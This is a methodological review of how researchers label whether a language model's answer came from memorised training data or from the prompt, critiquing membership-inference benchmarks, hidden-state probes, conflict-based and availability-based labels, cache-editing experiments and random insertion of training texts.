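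The team already had the embeddings they needed for a blind test, because they had computed them from the passages for the topic control. The embeddings came from a model unrelated to the nine they were studying, so a classifier trained on them would show how well the text alone predicts the labels.

Duan and colleagues had warned about this problem in likelihood tests, finding that a threshold set with newer non-members ends up "testing for temporal shift rather than membership". A trained probe is at greater risk because it can learn whichever feature of the hidden state best predicts the label, while a likelihood test uses only one number.

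The highest scores are also hard to explain by memory use alone. By the limit given earlier, a probe related to the label only through memory use could reach an AUC of 0.951 only if the model worked from memory for more than 90% of the members and fewer than 10% of the non-members, even though the passage was always in the prompt. Some of the score almost certainly comes from something else, possibly the date, or membership itself if training leaves a trace that the model doesn't use.

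### Were the non-members really unseen?

Yu and colleagues describe the WikiMIA members as Wikipedia text from before 20 March 2017 and the non-members as text from after 1 February 2018. They say they are highly confident that the models did not train on the non-members. If those dates are right, this is very unlikely, because all nine models came out in 2024 and a developer who used Wikipedia would normally have taken a recent copy, which would include articles from 2018.

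These dates don't match the benchmark's documentation. Shi, Ajith and colleagues used pages created after 1 January 2023 as non-members. Since Yu and colleagues say that they kept the original split, 2018 is probably a mistake in their description. But even with the 2023 date, the labels are unreliable for Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Qwen2.5, as explained earlier. Shi, Ajith and colleagues anticipated this problem and designed WikiMIA so that they could keep adding newer events for newer models.

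The likelihood scores also suggest that the labels were out of date for the 2024 models. On five models that predate the 2023 articles, Shi, Ajith and colleagues got AUCs of 0.67 to 0.76 with Min-K%. On the 2024 models, none of the three likelihood tests exceeded 0.60. Yu and colleagues attribute their low scores to weak memorisation in modern models. The newer models may instead have trained on both groups, so that the events of 2023 no longer raised their loss. The models differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only weak evidence for this explanation.

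If a model trained on all 250 passages, a probe that separates them can't be detecting membership. It might be detecting exposure, because older articles have had more time to be copied around the web and may appear in the training data more often. Or it might be detecting the date, which would fit the labels equally well.

The BookMIA result doesn't provide independent support, because BookMIA's members and non-members, like WikiMIA's, differ in date, and they also differ in fame. The members are older books that ChatGPT had memorised, and the non-members are new books. Yu and colleagues instead describe the members as books in the Books3 collection and the non-members as books outside it, and argue on that basis that the result shows more than WikiMIA's difference in time.

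BookMIA also has many excerpts from each book. The team drew 250 excerpts from a set of 100 books, so most books probably contributed more than one. They describe ordinary cross-validation and mention no rule for keeping a book's excerpts in the same fold, so part of the probe's score could have come from recognising books.

### Two readings of the chance result on MIMIR

Yu and colleagues treat the scores of about 0.5 on MIMIR as a limit of their method. They say the members are Pile documents and the non-members are Wikipedia and patent documents, so membership coincides with the source of the text. In their view, the probe works only when the two groups come from comparable sources.

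If that description were right, the result would help the paper's case, because a probe that did not separate patents from web pages would be unlikely to depend on something as subtle as a date. But the result would also be very odd. When labels coincide with the source of a text, a classifier can normally score well by recognising the source, so this kind of mismatch should raise the AUC rather than lower it to 0.5.

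In another appendix, the team describes the same data differently, as Wikipedia articles from the Pile's training set and comparable held-out Wikipedia articles. This description matches how Duan and colleagues built the benchmark, so both sets of articles come from the same copy of Wikipedia.

The probe's scores suggest that it detects dates rather than membership. It scored well on two benchmarks where members and non-members differ in date, and at chance on the one where they don't.

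The result can't settle the question, because MIMIR's labels describe the Pile. They are valid for models trained on it, such as Pythia, but nobody outside the companies knows whether Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B or Qwen2.5 was. Even if one of them was, a Wikipedia article that the Pile's makers held out was still on Wikipedia, where other developers would have collected it along with the rest. For these models, a "non-member" article was probably about as likely to be in the training data as a "member" article.

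A perfect membership detector and a date detector would then both score about 0.5 on MIMIR. The experiment amounts to another shuffled-label test. It suggests that the procedure doesn't produce high scores when there is no difference to detect, but it can't show what the probe detected on WikiMIA. With only 250 passages in each group, the standard error is about 0.026, so a true AUC of 0.54 would be hard to distinguish from chance.

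### Labels that leaked into the direction

The main probe chooses its directions without labels. Yu and colleagues also tried a supervised version, in which each layer's direction runs from the average difference for non-members to the average difference for members. This raised the AUC on all three models they tested:

| Model | Direction chosen without labels | Direction chosen with labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
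| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.957 | 0.981 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.825 | 0.969 |
| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | 0.947 | 0.974 |

They calculated these directions from the labels of 100 passages, then scored the probe on all 250, including those 100. Cross-validation normally keeps the test passages' labels out of training, but here the labels of two-fifths of the passages had already influenced the directions.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the hidden states contain no information about membership, and that each passage's difference consists of 4,096 independent random numbers. The probe is the direction from the average of 50 non-members to the average of 50 members. Each of these passages shifts its own group's average slightly towards itself, and the small shifts add up over 4,096 dimensions. The 50 members would therefore score about 6.4 standard deviations above the middle and the 50 non-members about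 6.4 below it, while the other 150 passages would be scattered around the middle. The AUC over all 250 passages would be about 0.82, even though the probe had learned nothing that applies to a new passage.

Real hidden states vary mostly along far fewer directions, so the inflation would be smaller, and this calculation doesn't show how much of the improvement was real. The shuffled-label test would not have caught the leak either, because the team left the features unchanged when they shuffled the labels. They would have to recalculate the directions after shuffling to catch it. They could prevent the leak by calculating the directions from the training portion alone each time.

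The main results don't have this fault. They used the same 100 passages to choose directions, but without their labels.

### An earlier probe with labels assigned at random

Two years earlier, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection*, had trained a membership probe on activations without using date-based labels for training. They made their own labels as follows:

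1. Collect texts that the model can't have trained on, either because they are newer than the model or because ChatGPT has just written them.
2. Choose half of the texts at random and fine-tune a copy of the model on that half.
3. Train a linear probe on the copy's activations to tell the two halves apart.
4. Apply the probe to the original model's activations for the texts in question.

The training labels are correct, and because the halves are random, they don't correlate with date or topic. But fine-tuning on a small set of texts just before the measurement may leave a very different trace from training on a text once among trillions of tokens.

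Liu, Zhu and colleagues then tested the probe on three kinds of data. ArxivMIA is their own benchmark of abstracts, with non-members from 2024 and members from an older collection. For the last two rows, they used a model whose developers had deliberately added benchmark questions to its pretraining data. These are the AUCs, taking the better of two versions of the probe where they tried both:

| Test data | Model | Best other test | Probe |
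| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WikiMIA | Pythia 2.8B | 0.655 | 0.698 |
| WikiMIA | OPT 6.7B | 0.658 | 0.681 |
| ArxivMIA | TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.548 | 0.592 |
| ArxivMIA | OpenLLaMA 13B | 0.559 | 0.603 |
| Medical questions, added once | 1.4B model | 0.530 | 0.540 |
| Common-sense questions, added twice | 1.4B model | 0.500 | 0.519 |

The probe beat the other tests in every row, though often only slightly. It did best where members and non-members differ in date. Even a probe trained on random halves could benefit from that difference. It may have learned to recognise text the model can easily predict, and text about events before the model's cutoff is usually easier to predict than text about later events.

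In the last two rows, the labels are known to be right and there is no obvious date difference. The standard error for these rows is about 0.014, so 0.540 is probably above chance and 0.519 may not be. These low scores don't prove that the date difference explains the higher ones, because one or two copies may leave too little trace to detect.

The probe also transferred poorly to harder data. On TinyLlama, a probe trained on Wikipedia text scored 0.518 on ArxivMIA, compared with 0.571 for one trained on abstracts.

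The highest WikiMIA score that Liu, Zhu and colleagues report is 0.743, also on TinyLlama. Yu and colleagues reached 0.951 with the main probe. The studies used different models, and the 2024 passages were only 32 tokens long, so the gap could have several causes. One likely cause is the training labels, because a probe trained to separate old articles from new ones can learn the date directly, which wouldn't help it separate random halves.

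### An experiment that could decide

The easiest check is to train a blind classifier on the same 250 passages, using the same five portions. A score of about 0.5 would make the date explanation much less plausible. Given the earlier blind results on WikiMIA, a score near 1.0 is far more likely. That would show that the probe could have relied on the text alone, but not that it did.

To find out, researchers would need a model with public training data. They could train the probe as Yu and colleagues did, on old members and new non-members, and then apply it unchanged to two other comparisons:

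| Comparison | If the probe detects dates | If it detects membership |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old members against new members | Well above 0.5 | About 0.5 |
| Members against non-members from the same period | About 0.5 | Well above 0.5 |

The first comparison needs texts of different ages that all appear in the training data about equally often, so that exposure doesn't differ too. For the second, the texts that go into training should be chosen at random. Wei and colleagues have already trained models with randomly inserted passages, including some from Wikipedia, so researchers could run the second comparison without pretraining a new model. If a probe scored above 0.5 on both comparisons, that would mean it used both kinds of information.

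A good score on the second comparison would show that training on a passage changes how the model processes it later, but not that the model used its memory to answer. Yu and colleagues call for experiments that would test this by forcing the model to use either the prompt or its memory, so that the source of each answer is known. Brink and colleagues cite earlier probes that partly do this by using prompts that contradict what the model learned in training.

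## What labels could replace membership?

Researchers can learn where an answer came from by controlling the prompt so that only one source could have produced that answer. They can also change the model's internal states and observe the effect, or randomly choose which texts go into the training data. None of these methods relies on a text's date, but each introduces its own error.

### Making the prompt contradict the model

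Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, labelled answers by setting the two sources against each other:

1. Ask the model to complete a statement without any document, such as "Goodreads is owned by", and record its answer ("Amazon").
2. Choose another answer of the same type that the model considers very unlikely ("Microsoft").
3. Put the false statement "Goodreads is owned by Microsoft" in the prompt and ask again.
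4. Label the new answer context-based if it is "Microsoft" and memory-based if it is "Amazon". Discard any other answer.

These conflict labels need no information about the training data. Few of them should be false, because the model can't have copied "Amazon" from the prompt and was very unlikely to produce "Microsoft" without it.

The team tested four models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. Most answers followed the prompt, so the team discarded many of those to get equal numbers of answers that did and didn't follow it, which left about 2,000 prompts per model. They trained linear probes on some kinds of fact and tested them on another. The best probe identified the answer's source 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy depended on which answers the team randomly discarded, with a standard deviation of up to 11 percentage points in some cases.

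Discarding the remaining answers also loses some that came from memory. After the false statement "Harney County has its capital city in Taiwan", Llama 3 8B answered "Burns", which is correct and not in the prompt. The team discarded this answer because the model had answered "Oregon" without the false statement. The method works best for facts the model always answers the same way. Augenstein points out that training data can contain contradictory versions of a fact, which makes a model's answers unstable. If websites disagree about when a bridge opened, the model may have retained two dates, and its first answer shows only one of them.

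Conflict labels can also correlate with how well known the subject is. Tighidet and colleagues found that subjects occurred more often in the Pile when the model answered from memory than when it followed the prompt. A probe could therefore do well by detecting how familiar the subject is. As a control, they trained probes on the first token of the prompt, which did no better than guessing. But a model processes the first token before it has the rest of the name, so this control can't rule out a familiarity signal at later tokens.

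The biggest difficulty with conflict labels is that they exist only where the prompt and the model's memory disagree. If Amazon is the owner of Goodreads in both, the answer is "Amazon" whichever source the model uses. A probe trained on contradictions may have learned to detect signs of a contradiction, such as a very improbable word in the prompt, and how the model resolved it. Those signs are missing when the sources agree. Brink and colleagues object that conflict labels confuse the source of an answer with how the model settles a disagreement. Tighidet and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover documents that agree with the model's memory or are unrelated to it.

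A researcher could try to get around this by changing the answer in a document that agrees with the model. If the model's answer changes too, perhaps it was also copying from the original document. Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, made such changes for ATLAS, an older model trained together with a search component. They used only questions that ATLAS answered correctly with and without a document, and measured

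log [P(false answer) / P(true answer)]

with the original document and with the altered one. A large rise means that the model follows the document. When ATLAS could use either source, it relied more on the document than on its memory.

But small changes of wording could reverse the result. These are the model's answers to "What is the capital of Sweden?":

| What the document in the prompt stated | Answer | Probability |
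| --- | --- | --- |
| Stockholm became Sweden's capital | Stockholm | 0.84 |
| Milan became Sweden's capital | Milan | 0.95 |
| Milan is the capital (no country named) | Stockholm | 0.51 |
| Milan became famous in Sweden | Milan | 0.98 |
| Milan became famous (no country named) | Stockholm | 0.67 |

Because the source depends so much on the exact document, a label obtained with an altered document is weak evidence about the original. The false statement may change how the model treats the document.

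### Leaving the model only one source

Brink and colleagues avoid contradictions by building prompts from which one of the two sources is missing. Their procedure, AttriWiki, starts from 20,000 Wikipedia pages. Suppose that the paragraph about the road bridge names its engineer. The procedure would then:

1. test whether the model can name the engineer without the paragraph, using a dialogue, a question and a text to continue;
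2. if any of these works, remove every mention of the engineer from the paragraph, so that the name has to come from memory;
3. if none works, keep the engineer's name and remove a different name instead, so that the answer has to come from the paragraph;
4. add a cue such as "The engineer of the bridge is called" and record the model's hidden states as it answers.

GPT-4o mini, a commercial model, rewrote the paragraphs and added the cues. The team produced between 24,000 and 27,000 labelled examples for each of three models. They kept all examples from the same article together in either the training set or the test set.

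They trained a linear probe on the last layer, and another on a weighted average of all layers,

h̄ = Σ α_ℓ h_ℓ,

where h_ℓ is the hidden state at layer ℓ and the weights α_ℓ are learned and add up to 1. They also tried a small neural network on a similar average. For comparison, they trained two classifiers on the passages alone. The scores below are averages of the F1 scores for the two classes, and guessing gives about 0.5. The hidden states come from the first token of each answer.

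| Model | Better text-only classifier | Last layer | All layers, linear | All layers, neural network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.663 | 0.841 | 0.919 | 0.922 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 0.667 | 0.844 | 0.922 | 0.933 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.675 | 0.835 | 0.912 | 0.926 |

The text-only scores show that some of the labels can be predicted from the passages alone. Passages for memory-based answers had more general vocabulary, such as names of countries and nationalities. The probes score far higher, so they also use something else.

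The extra signal in the hidden states could still be a shortcut. The text-only classifiers were given the passage but not the answer. A classifier given both could match almost every label by checking whether the answer appears in the passage. The labels also correlate with how famous the name is, because every memory-based example concerns a name the model could recall and every context-based example concerns one it could not. This may help explain why scores rose to between 0.94 and 0.96 when the team used hidden states from the last token of the name.

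The all-layer linear probe also did well on two question-answering datasets. Its accuracy was 0.92 to almost 1.00 on SQuAD, where the team kept only questions that the model could not answer without the accompanying paragraph, and 0.96 to almost 1.00 on WebQuestions, which has no paragraphs. However, the correct label is always "context" in SQuAD and always "memory" in WebQuestions, so a probe that detected whether the answer was in the prompt would do well on both.

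Three further tests on altered versions of SQuAD are more informative:

| Prompt | Result for the linear probe |
| --- | --- |
| A fact the model knows, with an unrelated paragraph | "Memory" for 92% of answers |
| An unrelated paragraph that happens to contain the answer (a decoy) | Accuracy of 72.4% |
| A fact the model knows, with the paragraph that states it | "Context" for 87.1% of answers |

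A probe that only checked whether the answer was in the prompt would get nearly all the decoys wrong, and one that only detected familiar facts would output "memory" in the last row. The results are evidence against either shortcut alone, though a probe could combine them. The neural network was only 54.1% accurate on the decoys, so its slightly higher scores in the main test probably came from relying more on the repeated answer. The team reports the decoy test only for Llama.

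Some of the linear probe's apparent errors on decoys may be correct predictions. ATLAS answered "Milan" after a sentence that said only that Milan was well known in Sweden, so a model can copy from text that doesn't answer the question. Brink and colleagues also didn't check that every decoy paragraph was irrelevant.

The last row of the table matters most for retrieval systems, because both sources contain the answer. Nobody knows which source the model used for those answers, so the 87.1% can't be scored as right or wrong. Brink and colleagues' labels record which source was available. When only one was available, the model must have used it, but a probe trained on such cases may have learned to detect which source was available instead of which one the model used.

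Brink and colleagues also tested their probe, without retraining it, on the kind of contradictory prompts Tighidet and colleagues used. It scored 0.77 to 0.81, higher than Tighidet and colleagues' own probe on all three models, by 0.04 on Qwen2.5 7B and 0.13 on Llama 3.1 8B. Brink and colleagues take this as evidence that training without contradictions is better. But the improvement may come from other differences between the probes. Theirs combines all layers and uses the hidden state after the model has begun its answer, while the older one uses one layer and stops at the last token of the prompt. On facts about companies and products, which AttriWiki hardly covers, their probe did worse than the older one on Qwen2.5 7B, scoring 0.63 against 0.76.

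Each new model needs its own labels, because models learn different facts. Adding Qwen2.5 7B cost only $2.33 in GPT-4o mini fees, and each model took at most about ten hours on one graphics processor.

### Changing the model's state after it answers

It would be simpler to ask the model where its answer came from. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, studied how models answer that question. They gave four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters a one-sentence document and a question, then asked whether the answer came from the document ("context") or from the model's own knowledge ("knowledge"). The typical results for "What is the capital of France?" were:

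| Document | Answer | Reported source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | context |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | context |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | knowledge |

The model might produce this report by checking whether the document supports the answer, or the report might depend on information stored when the model answered. To find out which, the team edited the model's key-value cache. As a model processes text, it stores numbers called keys and values for each token in each layer, and later tokens use these through attention. The cached numbers for a question depend on which document came before it.

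After the model answered, the team changed part of its cache and then asked for the source of the answer. In the first experiment, they deleted the document's part of the cache or replaced it with another document's. No report changed on any model, even though the models could quote the replacement document. A model given "The capital of France is Tokyo" that had answered "Tokyo" still reported "context" after the team replaced that sentence with one about Canada.

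Next, the team left the document unchanged and replaced the cache for the question and answer with one from a run that had the same question and answer but a different document. Every report then matched the run that supplied the cache. For example, if the model had answered "Paris" after the sentence about snow, and the team copied in the cache from a run with the true sentence about France, the model reported "context". With longer paragraphs from Wikipedia, between 97.2% and 100% of reports matched the run that supplied the cache.

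So the report depends on information that the model computed while it was processing the question and producing the answer. The team looked for this information by averaging the difference in cached values between runs with a supporting document and runs with an irrelevant one:

d = average of (V_supporting − V_irrelevant).

They then added or subtracted a multiple of d in the question-and-answer cache of the two smaller models. Changes three times the size of the average difference reversed 98.9% to 100% of reports, while random changes of the same size reversed at most 1.1%.

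Finally, they applied twice the average difference while the model was still answering, using questions where the document and the model's memory disagreed. They told the model to use one source and pushed it towards the other:

| Pushed towards | OLMo 3 7B: answers that switched | Qwen3 8B: answers that switched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory | 71% | 51% |
| Document | 85% | 73% |

Random changes switched at most 4.1% of answers, except when they pushed OLMo towards the document, where they switched 24%. The cached information is therefore connected to which source the model uses, and doesn't only affect what it reports afterwards.

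This still doesn't make the reports reliable labels. Afendulev and colleagues say that the cached information may record that a relevant document was available, that the model used it, or both. When the document contains the answer "Paris" and the model has also learned that answer, the model reports "context", but the experiment can't show whether it needed the document. The high percentages aren't accuracy rates either, because the team kept only runs in which both the answer and the original report were as expected, which was 92% to 100% of runs in most conditions.

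They tried to separate use from availability by keeping the document the same and changing only the instruction. They gave the model a document that named the wrong city and told it either to follow the document or to prefer its own knowledge. They kept the facts for which both the answer and the report switched as expected, along with matching results for an irrelevant document. About 48% of facts qualified on OLMo and 78% on Qwen. For these facts, the report changed even though the same document was available both times. But the instruction could have influenced the report, and the answers differed too, so they don't claim to have isolated a signal of use.

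Another difficulty arises when the model could answer from either source. Suppose a researcher blocks the model's access to the paragraph about the bridge while it answers, and it still says 1931. This shows the model can answer from memory, but it may have used the paragraph when it had access. Measuring how far the probability of "1931" falls would give an estimate of the paragraph's contribution instead of a yes or no. Such methods exist, but Augenstein warns that they require a lot of computation and access to all of the model's parameters, and can give contradictory results when researchers apply them to only some of those parameters.

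### Choosing training texts at random

Researchers who train their own models can randomly choose which texts to include. Wei and colleagues did this for the Hubble models described earlier, and the texts that were assigned zero copies serve as non-members.

Random assignment removes differences of date, topic and fame between members and non-members because every text has the same chance of being a member. A blind classifier can then score above 0.5 only by luck, so a detector that does better than chance would explain must be responding to an effect of the training.

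The AUCs of the plain loss test on the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens were:

| Copies of each member | Passages from unpopular books | Invented biographies | Exam questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.538 | 0.529 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.652 | 0.628 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.897 | 0.857 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Any number above zero | 0.629 | 0.692 | 0.673 |

These labels are about as accurate as membership labels can be, but they still record only exposure. How much a model can produce from the same exposure depends on the question. Wei and colleagues inserted chats into training data between people with made-up usernames, whose messages reflected their interests. When an 8-billion-parameter model was given a username and ten descriptions of people, it did little better than chance at picking the right description. When it was given a description and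 ten usernames, it picked the right username up to 34% of the time for chats with 64 copies, compared with 10% by chance.

Random assignment gives even less information about whether a model used its memory when the text is also in the prompt. The invented biographies include random ID numbers, which a model can't produce from memory unless it trained on them, and this removes one of the two kinds of error described earlier. (This doesn't work for every detail. Wei and colleagues chose names to suit each person's nationality, so a model could guess the nationality from the name.) But if the biography is in the prompt, the model may copy the ID number from there even when it has memorised it. If 70% of members' answers came from the prompt, a perfect detector of memory use would have an AUC of only 0.65 against these labels.

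Researchers could combine random insertion with conflict labels by randomly choosing which biographies to add to the training data, then putting a version with a different ID number in the prompt. If the model gave the original number, it would have used its memory, and comparing members with non-members would show how far training on a biography caused that answer. The result would still apply only to prompts that contradict the training data.

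Fine-tuning can control exposure with less compute. Capano and Böhler (2026) used it in *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning* to study ConTextTab, a model that predicts a missing table value from example rows. Their method, ICLMEM, removes duplicate rows, divides the rest into members and non-members, and checks that the values to be predicted have similar distributions in both groups. It also scrambles those values so that the model has to learn improbable pairings.

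To test whether the model memorised a row, Capano and Böhler use prompts whose examples don't indicate the correct answer. If a value could be "yes" or "no", the prompt contains the same row twice, once with each answer, so the model can rely only on its parameters. They average the model's loss over 48 variations of this prompt and subtract the result for the model before fine-tuning, since some rows are easy to predict without training on them.

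They found signs of memorisation in eight of ten tasks, with AUCs of up to 0.67. Part of this could be chance, because they ran 1,128 tests and counted any AUC above 0.5 as detectable. The signal also depended on unusual training, in which the model saw the same rows with the same examples over many passes. When they trained on several tasks together with randomly chosen examples, as developers would, the number of tasks with a detectable signal fell from five to one. The remaining signal appeared only after ten passes, while developers normally make two to five.

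Controlled fine-tuning therefore gives correct labels for an artificial kind of exposure, and a probe trained on them may not work on ordinary pretraining data. ICLMEM's uninformative prompts come closer to measuring memory use, because the prompt can't supply the answer. But neither these prompts nor AttriWiki's prompts for memory-based answers show what the model does when a useful document is present.

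### Making do with membership labels

Some researchers will have to use membership labels, for example because they are studying a model they can't retrain and need to know about documents that match what it has memorized. They can still avoid many of the labels' problems.

Researchers should record how many times each text appears in the training data instead of a yes or no, count near-duplicates separately, and state which stages of the training data they searched. They should also report results separately for different numbers of copies. On the Hubble book passages, the AUC is 0.629 when all copy counts are combined, but it ranges from 0.539 for one copy to 0.996 for 64.

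Researchers should leave out texts with uncertain labels. These include members only presumed to be in the training data, and non-members that have near-duplicates there or were online before the model's cutoff. Removing them can make members and non-members less alike, since texts without near-duplicates tend to be unusual, so researchers should then match the two groups by date, topic, source and length, and report how many texts they removed. They should also keep passages from the same book or article together when they split the texts into training and test sets.

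Studies that use probes should report a blind baseline on the same texts and data split. If the probe uses hidden states from the model's answer, the baseline should have access to the answer as well as the prompt. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) supports this with results on probes that predict whether an answer is correct. A simple classifier using ten features of the visible answer did as well as the probes or better. Labels made by rules of thumb also created a false signal that persisted on other data, so success on a second dataset isn't enough to show that a signal is real.

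The same paper includes a task in which the wording of a statement can't give away its label. The model has to judge whether the statement gives the correct final position of an ant that has moved around a grid. The false statements use correct positions swapped from other puzzles, and a control that saw only the statement scored exactly 0.500, no better than chance. On short paths, a probe scored 0.70, compared with 0.59 for a measure based on the model's own output. Because the statement's wording can't explain this difference, it is much better evidence that the hidden states contain information the output measure misses.

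Researchers can run another check on the Hubble models, because Wei and colleagues released matching models trained on the same corpus without the inserted texts. A researcher can train a second probe on one of these matching models, using the same labels. This probe should score about 0.5, because neither group of texts was in that model's training data. A higher score would mean the probe was detecting a difference between the texts or benefiting from a fault in the procedure.

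If the probe passes these checks, the researcher can report a difference between groups, for example that hidden states for passages with at least 16 copies differ from those for matched passages with none. The report should give the difference's size and margin of error. Before claiming that a particular answer came from memory, the researcher would have to test the probe on answers whose source was known, including some where the prompt also contained the answer.
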